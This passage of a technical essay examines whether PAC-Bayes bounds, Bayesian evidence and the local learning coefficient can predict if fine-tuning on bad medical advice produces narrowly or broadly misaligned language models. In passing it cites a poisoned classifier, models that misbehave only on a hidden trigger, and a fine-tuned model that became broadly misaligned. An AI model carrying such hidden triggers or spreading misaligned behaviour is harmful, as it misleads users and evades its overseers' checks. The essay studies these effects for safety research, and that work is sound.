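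3. Move from $P$ to $Q$. For any function $f$ of the model, the average of $f$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under $P$. Setting $f = 2n(R-\hat R)^2$ and rearranging gives the bound.

Choosing $P$ after seeing the training data invalidates the swap in step 2, and the formula can then give nonsense. For example, setting $P$ equal to $Q$ makes the KL term zero. With 6,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty would then be 0.026 for any model, even one that has memorized the 6,000 answers and fails on every new question.

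The pretrained weights are a natural centre for the prior because they exist before fine-tuning begins, but pretraining must not have included the fine-tuning examples. The weights can still encode general knowledge of the subject. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) stress in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that the prior must be independent of the particular sample but may reflect the distribution it came from.

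A developer can also use part of the data to choose a better prior. Suppose they fine-tune on 3,000 of the 6,000 examples, centre the prior on the result, continue training on all 6,000, and compute the bound on the 3,000 examples that weren't used to choose the prior. The second stage may move the weights only a short way, so the KL term can be much smaller, although $n$ is halved. If the model is already broadly misaligned after the first stage, a tight bound mainly reflects how little the weights moved from that point.

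### Distance moved and noise tolerated

To turn the theorem into a measurement of a fine-tuned model, let the prior be Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, and let the posterior be noise of the same size around the fine-tuned weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The KL divergence is the average, under $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. A draw from $Q$ is $\theta_0 + \Delta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise, so

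$$\ln\frac{q}{p} = \frac{\|\Delta+\varepsilon\|^2 - \|\varepsilon\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2 + 2\Delta^\top\varepsilon}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The noise has mean zero, so the last term averages out, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The penalty depends only on the ratio of distance to noise, so a model that has moved twice as far must tolerate twice the noise to get the same penalty. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, which is why PAC-Bayes bounds can work for models with far more weights than training examples. It can still affect the penalty indirectly, because the noise is added to every weight and a larger model may tolerate less of it per weight.

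Making $\sigma$ large shrinks the KL term but raises the training error under noise. In the quadratic approximation near a minimum, that rise is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the average-case sharpness. If we ignore the small logarithmic term, the bound exceeds the noise-free training error by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + \frac{\|\Delta\|}{2\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

The best $\sigma$ satisfies $\sigma^3 = \|\Delta\|/(2\sqrt n\,\mathrm{tr}(H))$, and putting it back in gives an excess of

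$$\tfrac32\,\mathrm{tr}(H)^{1/3}\left(\frac{\|\Delta\|}{2\sqrt n}\right)^{2/3}.$$

So quadrupling the trace of the Hessian loosens the bound as much as doubling the distance. Flatness alone doesn't determine the guarantee, and a very flat solution far from the pretrained model can have a worse one than a sharper solution nearby.

A finer version looks at curvature only along the path that training took. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, extend to transformers a bound that Ju and colleagues derived in 2022 for simpler networks. Its penalty is proportional to $\sum_i \sqrt{h_i}/\sqrt n$, where $h_i$ is at least as large as

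$$v_i^\top H_i^+ v_i$$

on every possible example. Here $v_i$ is the change in layer $i$'s weights and $H_i^+$ is that layer's Hessian with negative curvatures set to zero. Take a layer with curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another. Moving a distance of 3 along the first gives 9 and along the second gives 900, whereas the version with equal noise in all directions treats the two moves alike. The drawback is the phrase "every possible example", since training data can only suggest how large that maximum is.

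The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues is less damaging to a PAC-Bayes bound than to a sharpness measure alone. Rescaling LoRA's factors by $c$ changes the bound, because it changes both the distance from the prior and the tolerance to noise. But the theorem holds for every $Q$ at once, so a poor choice of $c$ loosens the bound without invalidating it, and one can search for the $c$ that makes it tightest.

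### Two solutions compared

Take two made-up solutions to the same fine-tuning problem with $n = 6{,}000$ examples and $\delta = 0.05$, for which $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is about 8.0. Solution A has moved a distance of 10 from the pretrained weights and tolerates noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, meaning that its training error under that noise stays close to its error without noise. Solution B has moved 15 and tolerates only $\sigma = 0.3$. Then

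$$\mathrm{KL}_A = \frac{10^2}{2(0.5)^2} = 200, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_B = \frac{15^2}{2(0.3)^2} = 1{,}250,$$

and the penalties are

$$\sqrt{\frac{200+8.0}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.13, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1{,}250+8.0}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.32.$$

If both have a training error of 0.02 under their noise, A's error on new examples is at most 0.15 and B's is at most 0.34, each with 95% confidence. The distance and the noise contribute about equally to the difference:

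| | Tolerates σ = 0.5 | Tolerates σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved 10 | 0.13 (solution A) | 0.22 |
| Moved 15 | 0.20 | 0.32 (solution B) |

Because the prior contains $\sigma$, we can't simply measure how much noise a model tolerates and then set $\sigma$ to match. Instead, we list $K$ candidate values in advance and require the bound to hold for all of them, which replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/K$ and adds $\ln K$ to the numerator. With twenty candidates, this adds about 3.0 to the numerator and raises A's penalty by about 0.001.

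The noise levels in the example are generous. With 6,000 examples, the penalty reaches 1 once the distance moved is about 155 times $\sigma$. Theorists call a bound this large vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. Suppose a model with seven billion weights tolerates noise of 0.001 on each, and training shifts every weight by only 0.00001. The total distance is 0.84, the KL term is about 350,000 and the penalty is 5.4. A better-placed prior, such as one informed by the pretrained model's internal representations, could reduce the penalty, but the plain Gaussian construction is usually useless for a whole language model.

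### Why a better guarantee does not settle breadth

Suppose models A and B were both trained on bad medical advice, and one is broadly misaligned and the other narrowly. If A has the better PAC-Bayes guarantee, A could still be either one, because the guarantee covers only new medical questions.

Two toy models show that the bound can rank either the narrow or the broad solution first. In the earlier model, which has separate weights for medical and general harm, the narrow solution is $(1,0)$ and the broad one is $(1,1)$. If training starts from $(0,0)$, the broad solution has moved further and has twice the KL term. In the second model, one weight $a$ produces harmful answers on every subject, and another weight $g$ cancels them outside medicine, so general harm is $a - g$. The broad solution is then $(1,0)$ and the narrow one is $(1,1)$, so the narrow solution has twice the KL term. In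 both models, the two solutions have the same error and curvature on the medical data. Whether a real language model is more like the first or the second depends on what pretraining put into its weights, which the theorem doesn't specify.

Even on medical questions, the model with the smaller bound can have the larger true error. B's bound of 0.34 is compatible with a true error of 0.01. Lamb and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they fine-tuned safety judges (language models that label other models' answers safe or unsafe) with ordinary LoRA and with far smaller adaptations. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled answers, ordinary LoRA had the lowest error, around 14%, but its bound was vacuous on every model. The most compressed adaptation had an error rate 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher, but its bound was close to that rate.

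### When the questions come from elsewhere

Since breadth concerns questions unlike the training data, the obvious next step is a theorem for a shifted distribution. Germain and colleagues proved one for classification with two labels. Here the labels could be "harmful" and "harmless". Call the training distribution $\mathcal S$ and the new one $\mathcal T$. Their starting point is an exact identity. Pick two models at random from $Q$ and show both the same question. If they disagree, exactly one is wrong, so on any distribution

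$$R(Q) = \tfrac12 d(Q) + e(Q),$$

where $d$ is the probability that the two disagree and $e$ the probability that both are wrong. Disagreement needs no labels, so one can measure it on the new questions directly. The joint error $e$ does need labels, which exist only for the training distribution. In its simplest form, the theorem carries $e$ across from one distribution to the other:

$$R_{\mathcal T}(Q) \le \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal T}(Q) + \beta\, e_{\mathcal S}(Q) + \eta.$$

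The factor $\beta$ is the largest ratio of an example's probability under $\mathcal T$ to its probability under $\mathcal S$, taken over examples that can occur in training. It accounts for new examples that resemble the old ones but turn up more often. The last term covers everything else:

$$\eta = \Pr_{\mathcal T}(\text{example cannot occur under } \mathcal S)\times \sup_h R_{\mathcal T\setminus\mathcal S}(h),$$

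where the supremum is the error of the worst model in the whole class on those examples.

**Training data alone cannot determine $\eta$.** Suppose 10% of users' questions are medical, of the same kind as those in the training set, and 90% are about other things. A test for narrowness counts the trained bad advice as correct on the medical questions and a harmless answer as correct on the rest. Then $\beta$ is 0.1. With a disagreement of 0.02 and a joint training error of 0.05, the first two terms add up to 0.015. But the class of all weight settings includes a model that answers every non-medical question harmfully, so $\eta$ is 0.9 and the bound is 0.915. Germain and colleagues assume that $\eta$ is small. That is sensible for their application, which adapts a classifier of product reviews from one kind of product to another, but it is plainly false here.

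They also count it as a strength of the theorem that $\beta$ and $\eta$ do not depend on $Q$. An algorithm that searches for a good posterior can ignore $\eta$, because it is the same for every posterior. This is a problem for predicting breadth, because the broad model and the narrow model get the same 0.9.

The disagreement term does differ between models, and it measures noise robustness on the relevant questions. To estimate it, one adds noise to the fine-tuned weights several times and checks whether the noisy copies answer general questions in the same way. If a fraction $p$ of the copies answer a question harmfully, the disagreement on it is $2p(1-p)$, which is zero both when none of them do and when all of them do. A firmly broad model and a firmly narrow one would therefore both look stable, and telling them apart would require reading their answers.

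Older bounds put the missing information in a separate term, $\lambda$. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) bounds the error on the new distribution by the training error, plus half the change in disagreement, plus $\lambda$, which is the difference between the two distributions in joint error, or how often two noisy copies of the model are both wrong. This $\lambda$ does depend on the model, but computing it requires knowing the joint error on general questions. For a stable model, that is almost the same as knowing how broadly the model generalizes. Reweighting the training examples can solve the problem when the two distributions cover the same inputs and agree on the labels, but reweighting a set of medical questions cannot add questions about marriage.

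A recent bound made for fine-tuned language models has the same gap. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, study models that learn to complete a task over several turns of conversation, from a weighted mixture of real and synthetic dialogues. They centre the prior on the pretrained model and bound the expected number of turns that the fine-tuned one needs. To the usual penalty they add a separate term for the difference between the training mixture and the real tasks:

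$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \sup_\pi \left|\,\mathbb E_{\text{real tasks}}[T^\pi] - \mathbb E_{\text{training mixture}}[T^\pi]\,\right|,$$

where $T^\pi$ is the number of turns that model $\pi$ needs. Again the supremum runs over all models under consideration, so for a given mixture it has one value for all of them. Carried over to misalignment, it would have to be at least as large as the gap between the broad model's behaviour on medical questions and on other questions, even when one is bounding the narrow model.

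### How tight the bounds are for language models

The best current bounds for language models use compression in place of Gaussian noise. To compute one, we round the trained weights to a few levels, which turns the model into a finite string of bits, and let $Q$ be that single model. The prior, fixed in advance, assigns a probability of roughly $2^{-b}$ to a model that takes $b$ bits to write down, so the KL term is about $b\ln 2$, plus a little for encoding the length of the string. The guarantee then covers the model that people will run instead of a noisy average, and nobody has to choose $\sigma$. Flatness still matters because flat solutions tolerate coarse rounding. Choosing among $K$ rounding schemes or adapter sizes adds $\log_2 K$ bits, as does choosing $\sigma$ from a grid of $K$ values.

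Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous compression bounds for language models in 2024. They kept the model's description short by combining LoRA with training in a random subspace, and in later work by using structured matrices and rounding after training. According to Lamb and colleagues, these bounds apply to the model's own error in predicting the next token. The results concern pretraining, and a guarantee that a model predicts ordinary text well has little to do with whether it gives harmful advice. Bounds for models adapted to a task are therefore more relevant.

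Madras and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and bound the error of a classifier defined by its prompt. The KL term is the negative log-probability that a language model, used as the prior, assigns to the prompt, so short, natural prompts have small KL terms. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a KL term of 17.4 once the prior model received a sentence describing the task. A long prompt that their search had optimized for accuracy alone had a KL term of 83.3. It made fewer errors than the short prompt in training (8.7% against 13.1%) but more on test data (14.1% against 11.2%), as one would expect from the theory.

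*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) post-trains a model using comparisons instead of gradients. At each step, an algorithm randomly modifies the weights, compares the resulting model with an earlier one on the whole training set, and keeps only the outcome of that comparison. After $b$ two-way comparisons, the procedure can have produced at most $2^b$ different final models, however many weights it changed. A union bound over those models limits the gap between training and true accuracy. This bound matches a PAC-Bayes bound with a KL term of $b \ln 2$, although it is not strictly a PAC-Bayes bound itself.

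**Reinforcement learning.** Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a lower bound on the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B on new prompts after training in which a program checks each answer. They train a large LoRA adapter, teach a much smaller one to imitate it, and then round each number in the small one to one of five levels. The theorem's complexity penalty depends only on the final description, not on the search that found it, so the large adapter adds nothing to the penalty. Language models also sample their answers at random, and Zhu and colleagues handle this second source of randomness by treating the answer as a fixed function of the prompt and some random numbers drawn independently of the model.

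Lamb and colleagues bound the probability that a safety judge mislabels an answer, when the answers come from a fixed model responding to a fixed distribution of prompts. Their smallest adapter for a judge with eight billion weights takes 80 bits: a two-bit number for each of 32 layers and a 16-bit scale that all the layers share.

| Source | What it bounds | Training examples | Guarantee | Measured |
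|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | Error of a prompted hate-speech classifier | 160 | At most 46.8% (90% confidence) | 11.2% |
| Labiad and colleagues | Gap between training and true accuracy, school mathematics | 7,473 | At most 8.5 points after 150 comparisons | Test accuracy rose 0.3 to 2.9 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy on new prompts in four domains | 439,000 to 2.5 million | At least 9 to 51 points above the base model | 6 to 11 points above the guarantee |
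| Lamb and colleagues, BeaverTails | Error of a safety judge | 300,567 | At most 16.9 to 22.6% | 16.2 to 21.3% |
| Lamb and colleagues, Egida | Error of a safety judge, jailbreak attempts | 792 | At most 36.0 to 39.5% | 14.3 to 20.4% |

(The confidence level is 95% except in the first row. The figure of 8.5 points comes from putting 150 comparisons into the inequality of Labiad and colleagues, and the gains beside it are averages over five runs on each of three models. Ranges for the judges cover five models.)

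Some of these guarantees are tight. On BeaverTails, for example, the bound is within about two points of the measured error. The comparison method is further from practical use because its guaranteed gap is larger than the improvement it is meant to certify, so the theorem alone does not prove that those models improved.

The tight results also come from unusual models. Lamb and colleagues got a vacuous bound from ordinary LoRA in every case, as did Zhu and colleagues when they applied it directly to Qwen3.5-4B, because the adapters take too many bits to encode. On BeaverTails the LoRA adapters took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The smallest would have a penalty of about 0.96 with 300,000 examples, and about 6.8 with the 6,000 examples of a typical misalignment experiment. To bring the penalty down to 0.2 with 6,000 examples, the adapter would have to fit into roughly 680 bits. One could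 train such an adapter on bad medical advice, but it might generalize more or less broadly than the ordinary LoRA model, and the bound would certify only that it had kept the medical behaviour.

A certificate might still help in choosing between models on the training distribution. Lamb and colleagues tested this with one judge on four datasets, picking the adapter either by its bound or by its error on a held-out tenth of the data. Average test error was 21.7% when they picked by the bound and 20.9% when they picked by held-out error. This small difference, from a single judge, gives no reason to prefer the bound as a predictor. The bound's advantage is that it needs no held-out data, but on the two smallest datasets a held-out test gave an equally tight guarantee once it used about 10% of the examples. Lamb and colleagues reply that a held-out test doesn't explain why a model generalizes,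 whereas the bound ties its guarantee to the simplicity of the adaptation. That is a fair point about explanation, though the link to simplicity is partly there by construction, because the formula includes description length as a term.

All four sets of guarantees for adapted models apply only to the distribution that supplied the examples. Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation whenever the prompts or the monitored model change. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to a new domain, but only with labelled examples from that domain. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, the complexity penalty disappears and only ordinary sampling error remains. With 1,000 general questions and 95% confidence, that error is about 3.9 percentage points, so a model that answers 2% of them harmfully has a true rate below 6% on questions from the same source. This guarantees something about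 breadth, but it uses no measurement of the weights. It also would not detect the misbehavior of Betley and colleagues' models that misbehaved only on a trigger, unless the trigger appeared among the questions.

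## From a guarantee to a forecast of which solution training finds

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for a trained model however training arrived at it, so the bound alone can't predict which model training will find. That prediction needs another claim about how training works. The usual claim is that training is roughly like drawing weights at random from a Bayesian posterior, where the probability of a setting of the weights depends on its prior probability and how well it fits the data. If that is right, and the broad and narrow solutions fit the medical data equally well, training will usually end at whichever kind fills more of the low-loss region near the pretrained weights. Flatness matters because a flat solution has more low-loss volume around it.

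### From description length to Bayesian evidence

Ahmed and colleagues credit Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with the first formal version of this idea, a 1997 argument based on description length. If a weight between −1 and 1 can move by up to 0.1 either way while the loss stays low, we need to name one of ten intervals to specify it, which takes 3.3 bits. If it can move by only 0.001, we need to name one of a thousand, which takes 10 bits. Over many weights the bits add up to $-\log_2$ of the fraction of weight space that the low-loss neighbourhood fills.

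The data also have to be encoded, and a model that predicts them better needs fewer bits for them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, combine the two costs. With a uniform prior, and in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the total for a neighbourhood $A$ is

$$-\ln P(A) + n\,\bar L(A),$$

where $P(A)$ is its prior probability, $n$ the number of training examples and $\bar L(A)$ the average loss per example inside it.

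Bayesian evidence replaces the sharp-edged neighbourhood with an integral. For a region $\alpha$ of weight space with prior density $\varphi$, the evidence and the free energy are

$$Z_\alpha = \int_\alpha \varphi(\theta)\,e^{-nL(\theta)}\,d\theta, \qquad F_\alpha = -\ln Z_\alpha.$$

The posterior odds of the broad region against the narrow one are $e^{F_{\text{narrow}} - F_{\text{broad}}}$, so each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The Laplace approximation evaluates the integral by treating the loss as quadratic around its minimum $\theta^*$:

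$$F \approx nL(\theta^*) - \ln\varphi(\theta^*) + \tfrac12\ln\det H + \tfrac d2\ln\frac{n}{2\pi},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. The curvature now enters through the determinant of the Hessian (the product of its eigenvalues) instead of the trace. Curvatures of 100 and 0.01 have the same determinant as curvatures of 1 and 1, and hence the same volume, although their trace is fifty times as large. A model can therefore look much sharper by the usual measure and still be no less likely under the posterior.

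Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, trace the use of a regularized determinant for neural networks to MacKay's work in 1992. For the gap between training and test loss, they recommend a different function of the same curvatures, $\mathrm{tr}\big(H(H+\delta I)^{-1}\big)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, $\delta$ is the strength of weight decay, and each direction adds between 0 and 1 to the trace. So even in this quadratic setting, the best function of the Hessian for a guarantee differs from the best one for predicting which solution training finds.

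### Why the determinant misleads

Neural networks have directions in which the loss does not curve. A LoRA adapter of rank 32 has at least 1,024 of them in every adapted matrix, because inserting an invertible 32 × 32 matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves their product unchanged. A single zero eigenvalue makes the Hessian's determinant zero and the estimated evidence infinite.

Adding the curvature of the prior to the Hessian keeps the result finite, but it can still be badly wrong. For one weight $w$ with loss $w^4$, a standard normal prior and 10,000 examples, the second derivative of the loss at zero is zero, so the corrected formula gives 1, the whole prior mass, as if the data did not constrain $w$ at all. The actual integral is about 0.07. The error is 2.6 nats for this one weight and would be 2,600 nats for a thousand such weights.

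Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the volume directly. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of it. *From Global to Local* (2025) contrasts the two cases. At an ordinary minimum,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto |\det H|^{-1/2}\,\epsilon^{d/2},$$

while at a degenerate one the exponent $d/2$ gives way to a smaller number $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, $\lambda$ is 1/2, and for $w^4$ it is 1/4. For the two-weight model with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 rather than 1, because the minima form a curve and only the direction across the curve costs anything.

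The link to the posterior takes three steps.

1. The factor $e^{-n(L-L^*)}$, where $L^*$ is the loss at the minimum, is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where it is well above.
2. The evidence is therefore roughly $e^{-nL^*}$ times the volume at tolerance $1/n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$.
3. Taking minus the logarithm gives $F \approx nL^* + \lambda\ln n$.

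Watanabe's full formula also has a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows and a term $-(m-1)\ln\ln n$, where the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that measures how strongly the degenerate directions meet. If every direction curves, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, which gives the Bayesian information criterion, with its penalty of $\tfrac12\ln n$ per parameter.

### Loss traded against volume

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply the formula to separate regions of one model's weight space. The posterior then concentrates on the region with the lowest value of

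$$nL_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha\ln n + c_\alpha,$$

where $c_\alpha$ absorbs the region's prior volume and the smaller terms.

Suppose the broad medical solution fits slightly worse, with a loss higher by 0.001 per example, but has a $\lambda$ lower by 2. These numbers are made up. With equal constants, the comparison depends on the number of examples:

| Examples | Cost of the broad solution's higher loss | Benefit of its lower λ | Net preference |
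|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.0 nats | 15.2 nats | broad, by 13.2 |
| 6,000 | 6.0 nats | 17.4 nats | broad, by 11.4 |
| 19,800 | 19.8 nats | 19.8 nats | neither |
| 50,000 | 50.0 nats | 21.6 nats | narrow, by 28.4 |

At 6,000 examples, the odds favor the broad solution by about 90,000 to 1. The penalty for a worse fit grows in proportion to $n$, while the benefit of volume grows only with $\log n$, so with enough data the better-fitting solution is always more probable.

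The constants can easily outweigh such a margin. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 around the pretrained weights, and the narrow and broad solutions lie at distances 1.0 and 1.1 from those weights. The extra distance adds $(1.1^2 - 1.0^2)/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 10.5$ nats to the broad solution's KL term, which nearly cancels that solution's advantage at 6,000 examples.

The two losses must also be almost exactly equal. The formula uses loss per example, while training software usually reports loss per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a gap of 0.001 per token is 0.2 per example, or 1,200 nats over 6,000 examples. To offset that gap, the broad solution's $\lambda$ would have to be lower by about 138, not 2. Two fine-tuned models whose reported losses agree to three decimal places may therefore have very different posterior probabilities.

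Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off in a network where they could calculate $\lambda$ exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. In one solution, the weights form a pentagon that represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with $\lambda = 7$ and a loss of 0.069. In another, they form a hexagon that represents all six, with $\lambda = 8.5$ and a loss of 0.048. Sampling from the posterior confirmed the main switch between solutions that the formula predicted as $n$ grew. Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moved through solutions in a similar order, and the estimated $\lambda$ jumped each time the loss suddenly dropped.

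The number of examples is fixed during fine-tuning, so expecting the simpler solution first requires treating training steps as if they were examples. The evidence for that resemblance comes from a tiny network. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to SGD. In Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model also had most of its coding skill before it became significantly misaligned, which doesn't fit well with a simple, broad solution coming first.

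### LoRA as a singular model

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, by Ferry, Monod and Yano, works out $\lambda$ for LoRA, one adapted layer at a time. It approximates the change in the network's output as linear in the update $BA$, so that fine-tuning becomes a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank. If the data could reveal every possible low-rank update, and the true update used the adapter's full rank, known results for that regression would give

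$$\lambda = \tfrac12\,r(m+d-r)$$

for an $m \times d$ matrix and rank $r$. For a 768 × 768 matrix with $r = 8$ this is 6,112, barely below half the number of trainable weights.

The estimates for a real model were far smaller. Ferry and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa base, a language model with 12 layers, on 512 sentence pairs scored for similarity. Every estimate was below 256, half the number of pairs, and the estimates differed strongly between layers. Adapters with the same rank and number of weights can thus have very different complexity. Gaps in $\lambda$ could conceivably be large enough to offset a visible difference in loss.

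In a synthetic experiment, the Hessian was good enough when the adapter's rank matched that of the true update. With both at rank 2, the quadratic approximation agreed with the estimated $\lambda$ in every layer. With a rank-8 adapter and a rank-1 true update, the estimates were far above the quadratic prediction. The unused rank adds directions that are flat to second order but not completely flat, as in the $w^4$ example. Practitioners usually choose the rank for convenience, without knowing how much the task needs, so the second case is probably more common.

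The analysis also gives a small example directly relevant to selection, with a rank-2 adapter and a 3 × 3 matrix. The data cannot distinguish the true update from a family of others. The value of $\lambda$ is 3 both at the true update and at another update that makes identical predictions on the data, but the multiplicity is 2 at the true update and 3 at the other. The posterior therefore puts more weight near the other update, by a factor proportional to $\ln n$, which is 8.7 at 6,000 examples. This preference comes from the way LoRA writes an update as a product, not from the data. The two updates could differ on any input that the data do not cover.

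It is unclear how far this carries over to a complete fine-tuning run. In a test on rotated digit images, the linear approximation's error was small early in training but eventually became as large as the change in output it was meant to describe. The theory also covers adapters in only one layer, but in practice they are added to many layers at once.

### Measuring the volume of a trained network

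Lau's group made $\lambda$ measurable for networks too large for exact calculation. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by letting the weights wander randomly near the trained solution, with a pull towards low loss and a tether to the starting point. If $H_n$ is the total loss over the $n$ examples and $\hat w$ the trained weights, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mathbb E[H_n(w)] - H_n(\hat w)}{\ln n},$$

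where the average is over the wandering weights. More room at low loss means a smaller rise and a lower $\hat\lambda$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the estimates match the known values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. For deep nonlinear networks it had no exact values to check against.

A forecast needs a very precise estimate of $\lambda$. At 6,000 examples, a difference of 2 in $\lambda$ corresponds to 17.4 nats of total loss, or 0.003 per example, and the random walk's error must be well below that. The method also assumes that $\hat w$ is a local minimum, but *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) warns that a checkpoint from the middle of training need not be one. If the walk finds weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, the numerator shrinks and can become negative, although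 a true volume exponent cannot be negative.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself. They mostly measure the region of weight settings around a trained network that give nearly the same output probabilities, within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They pick a random direction, find the distance at which the network's behaviour has changed too much, raise that distance to the power of the number of weights, and average over directions. In high dimensions, the average depends almost entirely on the rare directions with the longest distances. For a model with 31 million weights, a distance 1% longer than another contributes about $e^{308{,}000}$ times as much. Plain random sampling therefore underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. To reduce the error, they sample flatter directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimizer already collects. For Pythia 31M,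 a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing the trained network at random from its initial distribution at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

Their most relevant experiment compares two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One received ordinary training. The other also learned the normal training set, but was "poisoned" by an extra term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, even when Scherlis and Belrose measured it on ordinary training images, on which they describe the two networks' behaviour as indistinguishable. A measurement on the training data thus distinguished networks that behave differently elsewhere, which is what one would want for the medical models.

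The analogy has limits. The poisoned network had to memorize additional wrong answers, whereas a narrow medical model may need to encode only a condition that confines the bad advice to medicine. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the other only after about 30,000 steps, far more than most fine-tuning runs take. Scherlis and Belrose also do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Their figure for Pythia is about 830 million nats, and a difference of 11 nats is one part in 70 million of that.

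The posterior probability of broad misalignment counts all the low-loss weights that produce it, including weights that give differently worded answers. A neighbourhood of nearly identical behaviour around one network covers only one of these versions, so its volume is not quite what selection depends on. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to the needed total by measuring local entropy, the logarithm of the effective volume of good solutions at a chosen distance from a trained network. This avoids the limit of vanishing loss in the definition of $\lambda$. But if the distance is large enough to reach from the narrow solution to the broad one, the measured volume includes both kinds, and separating them requires testing how each sampled model behaves.

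### Does gradient training follow volume?

The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalize well fill more of the low-loss region than solutions that don't. The most direct test is "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training set, then compares its test accuracy with that of a network trained with gradients. Peleg and Hein found that the random networks did worse, while Yang and colleagues found them about as good in many cases. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used far more.

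To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues built image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Guessing would take too long even for these, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited. They could then work out how many weight settings produce each combination from the amount of avoidance needed to even out the visits. Some runs took more than three weeks. The table gives the range over three networks and two datasets, with full-batch gradient descent for comparison.

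| Training examples | Typical random solution, test accuracy | Gradient descent, test accuracy | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 to 33.4% | 53.6 to 61.2% | 21.2 to 30.2 |
| 300 | 61.5 to 70.5% | 72.8 to 84.1% | 8.3 to 16.6 |
| 600 | 65.6 to 77.1% | 71.0 to 89.0% | 5.4 to 13.5 |

The random solutions all fit the training set perfectly, but gradient descent did better in every case. The gap generally narrowed with more data, although for one network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data increase. I would be wary of applying the number 600 to language models, but the results are evidence against a forecast based on volume alone.

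The theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, and proves that guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider but better as it gets deeper.

All these experiments and proofs concern training from scratch and test accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. Fine-tuning searches only near one pretrained model, where the relative influence of volume and the optimizer could be different. Pakman and colleagues add that whether a model generalizes well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

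Which solution training finds also depends on the optimizer. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam, which rescales the update to each weight, partly undoes the advantage that simple functions get from filling more of weight space. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant.

### Does SGD seek flat minima?

The case for a preference starts from the noise in small batches. Ahmed and colleagues model SGD as a continuous random process and derive its long-run distribution near a minimum, which is proportional to

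$$e^{-(B/\eta)L(\theta)}$$

for batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$. This has the same form as a posterior under a uniform prior, but with $B/\eta$ in place of the number of examples. The substitution can reverse the forecast. With $B = 32$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the ratio is 32,000. In the made-up comparison above, the broad solution's worse fit then costs 32 nats and its volume is worth 20.7, so the narrow solution wins by about 11 nats, even if there are only 6,000 examples. At a learning rate of 0.01 the ratio is 3,200, and the broad solution wins by about 13.

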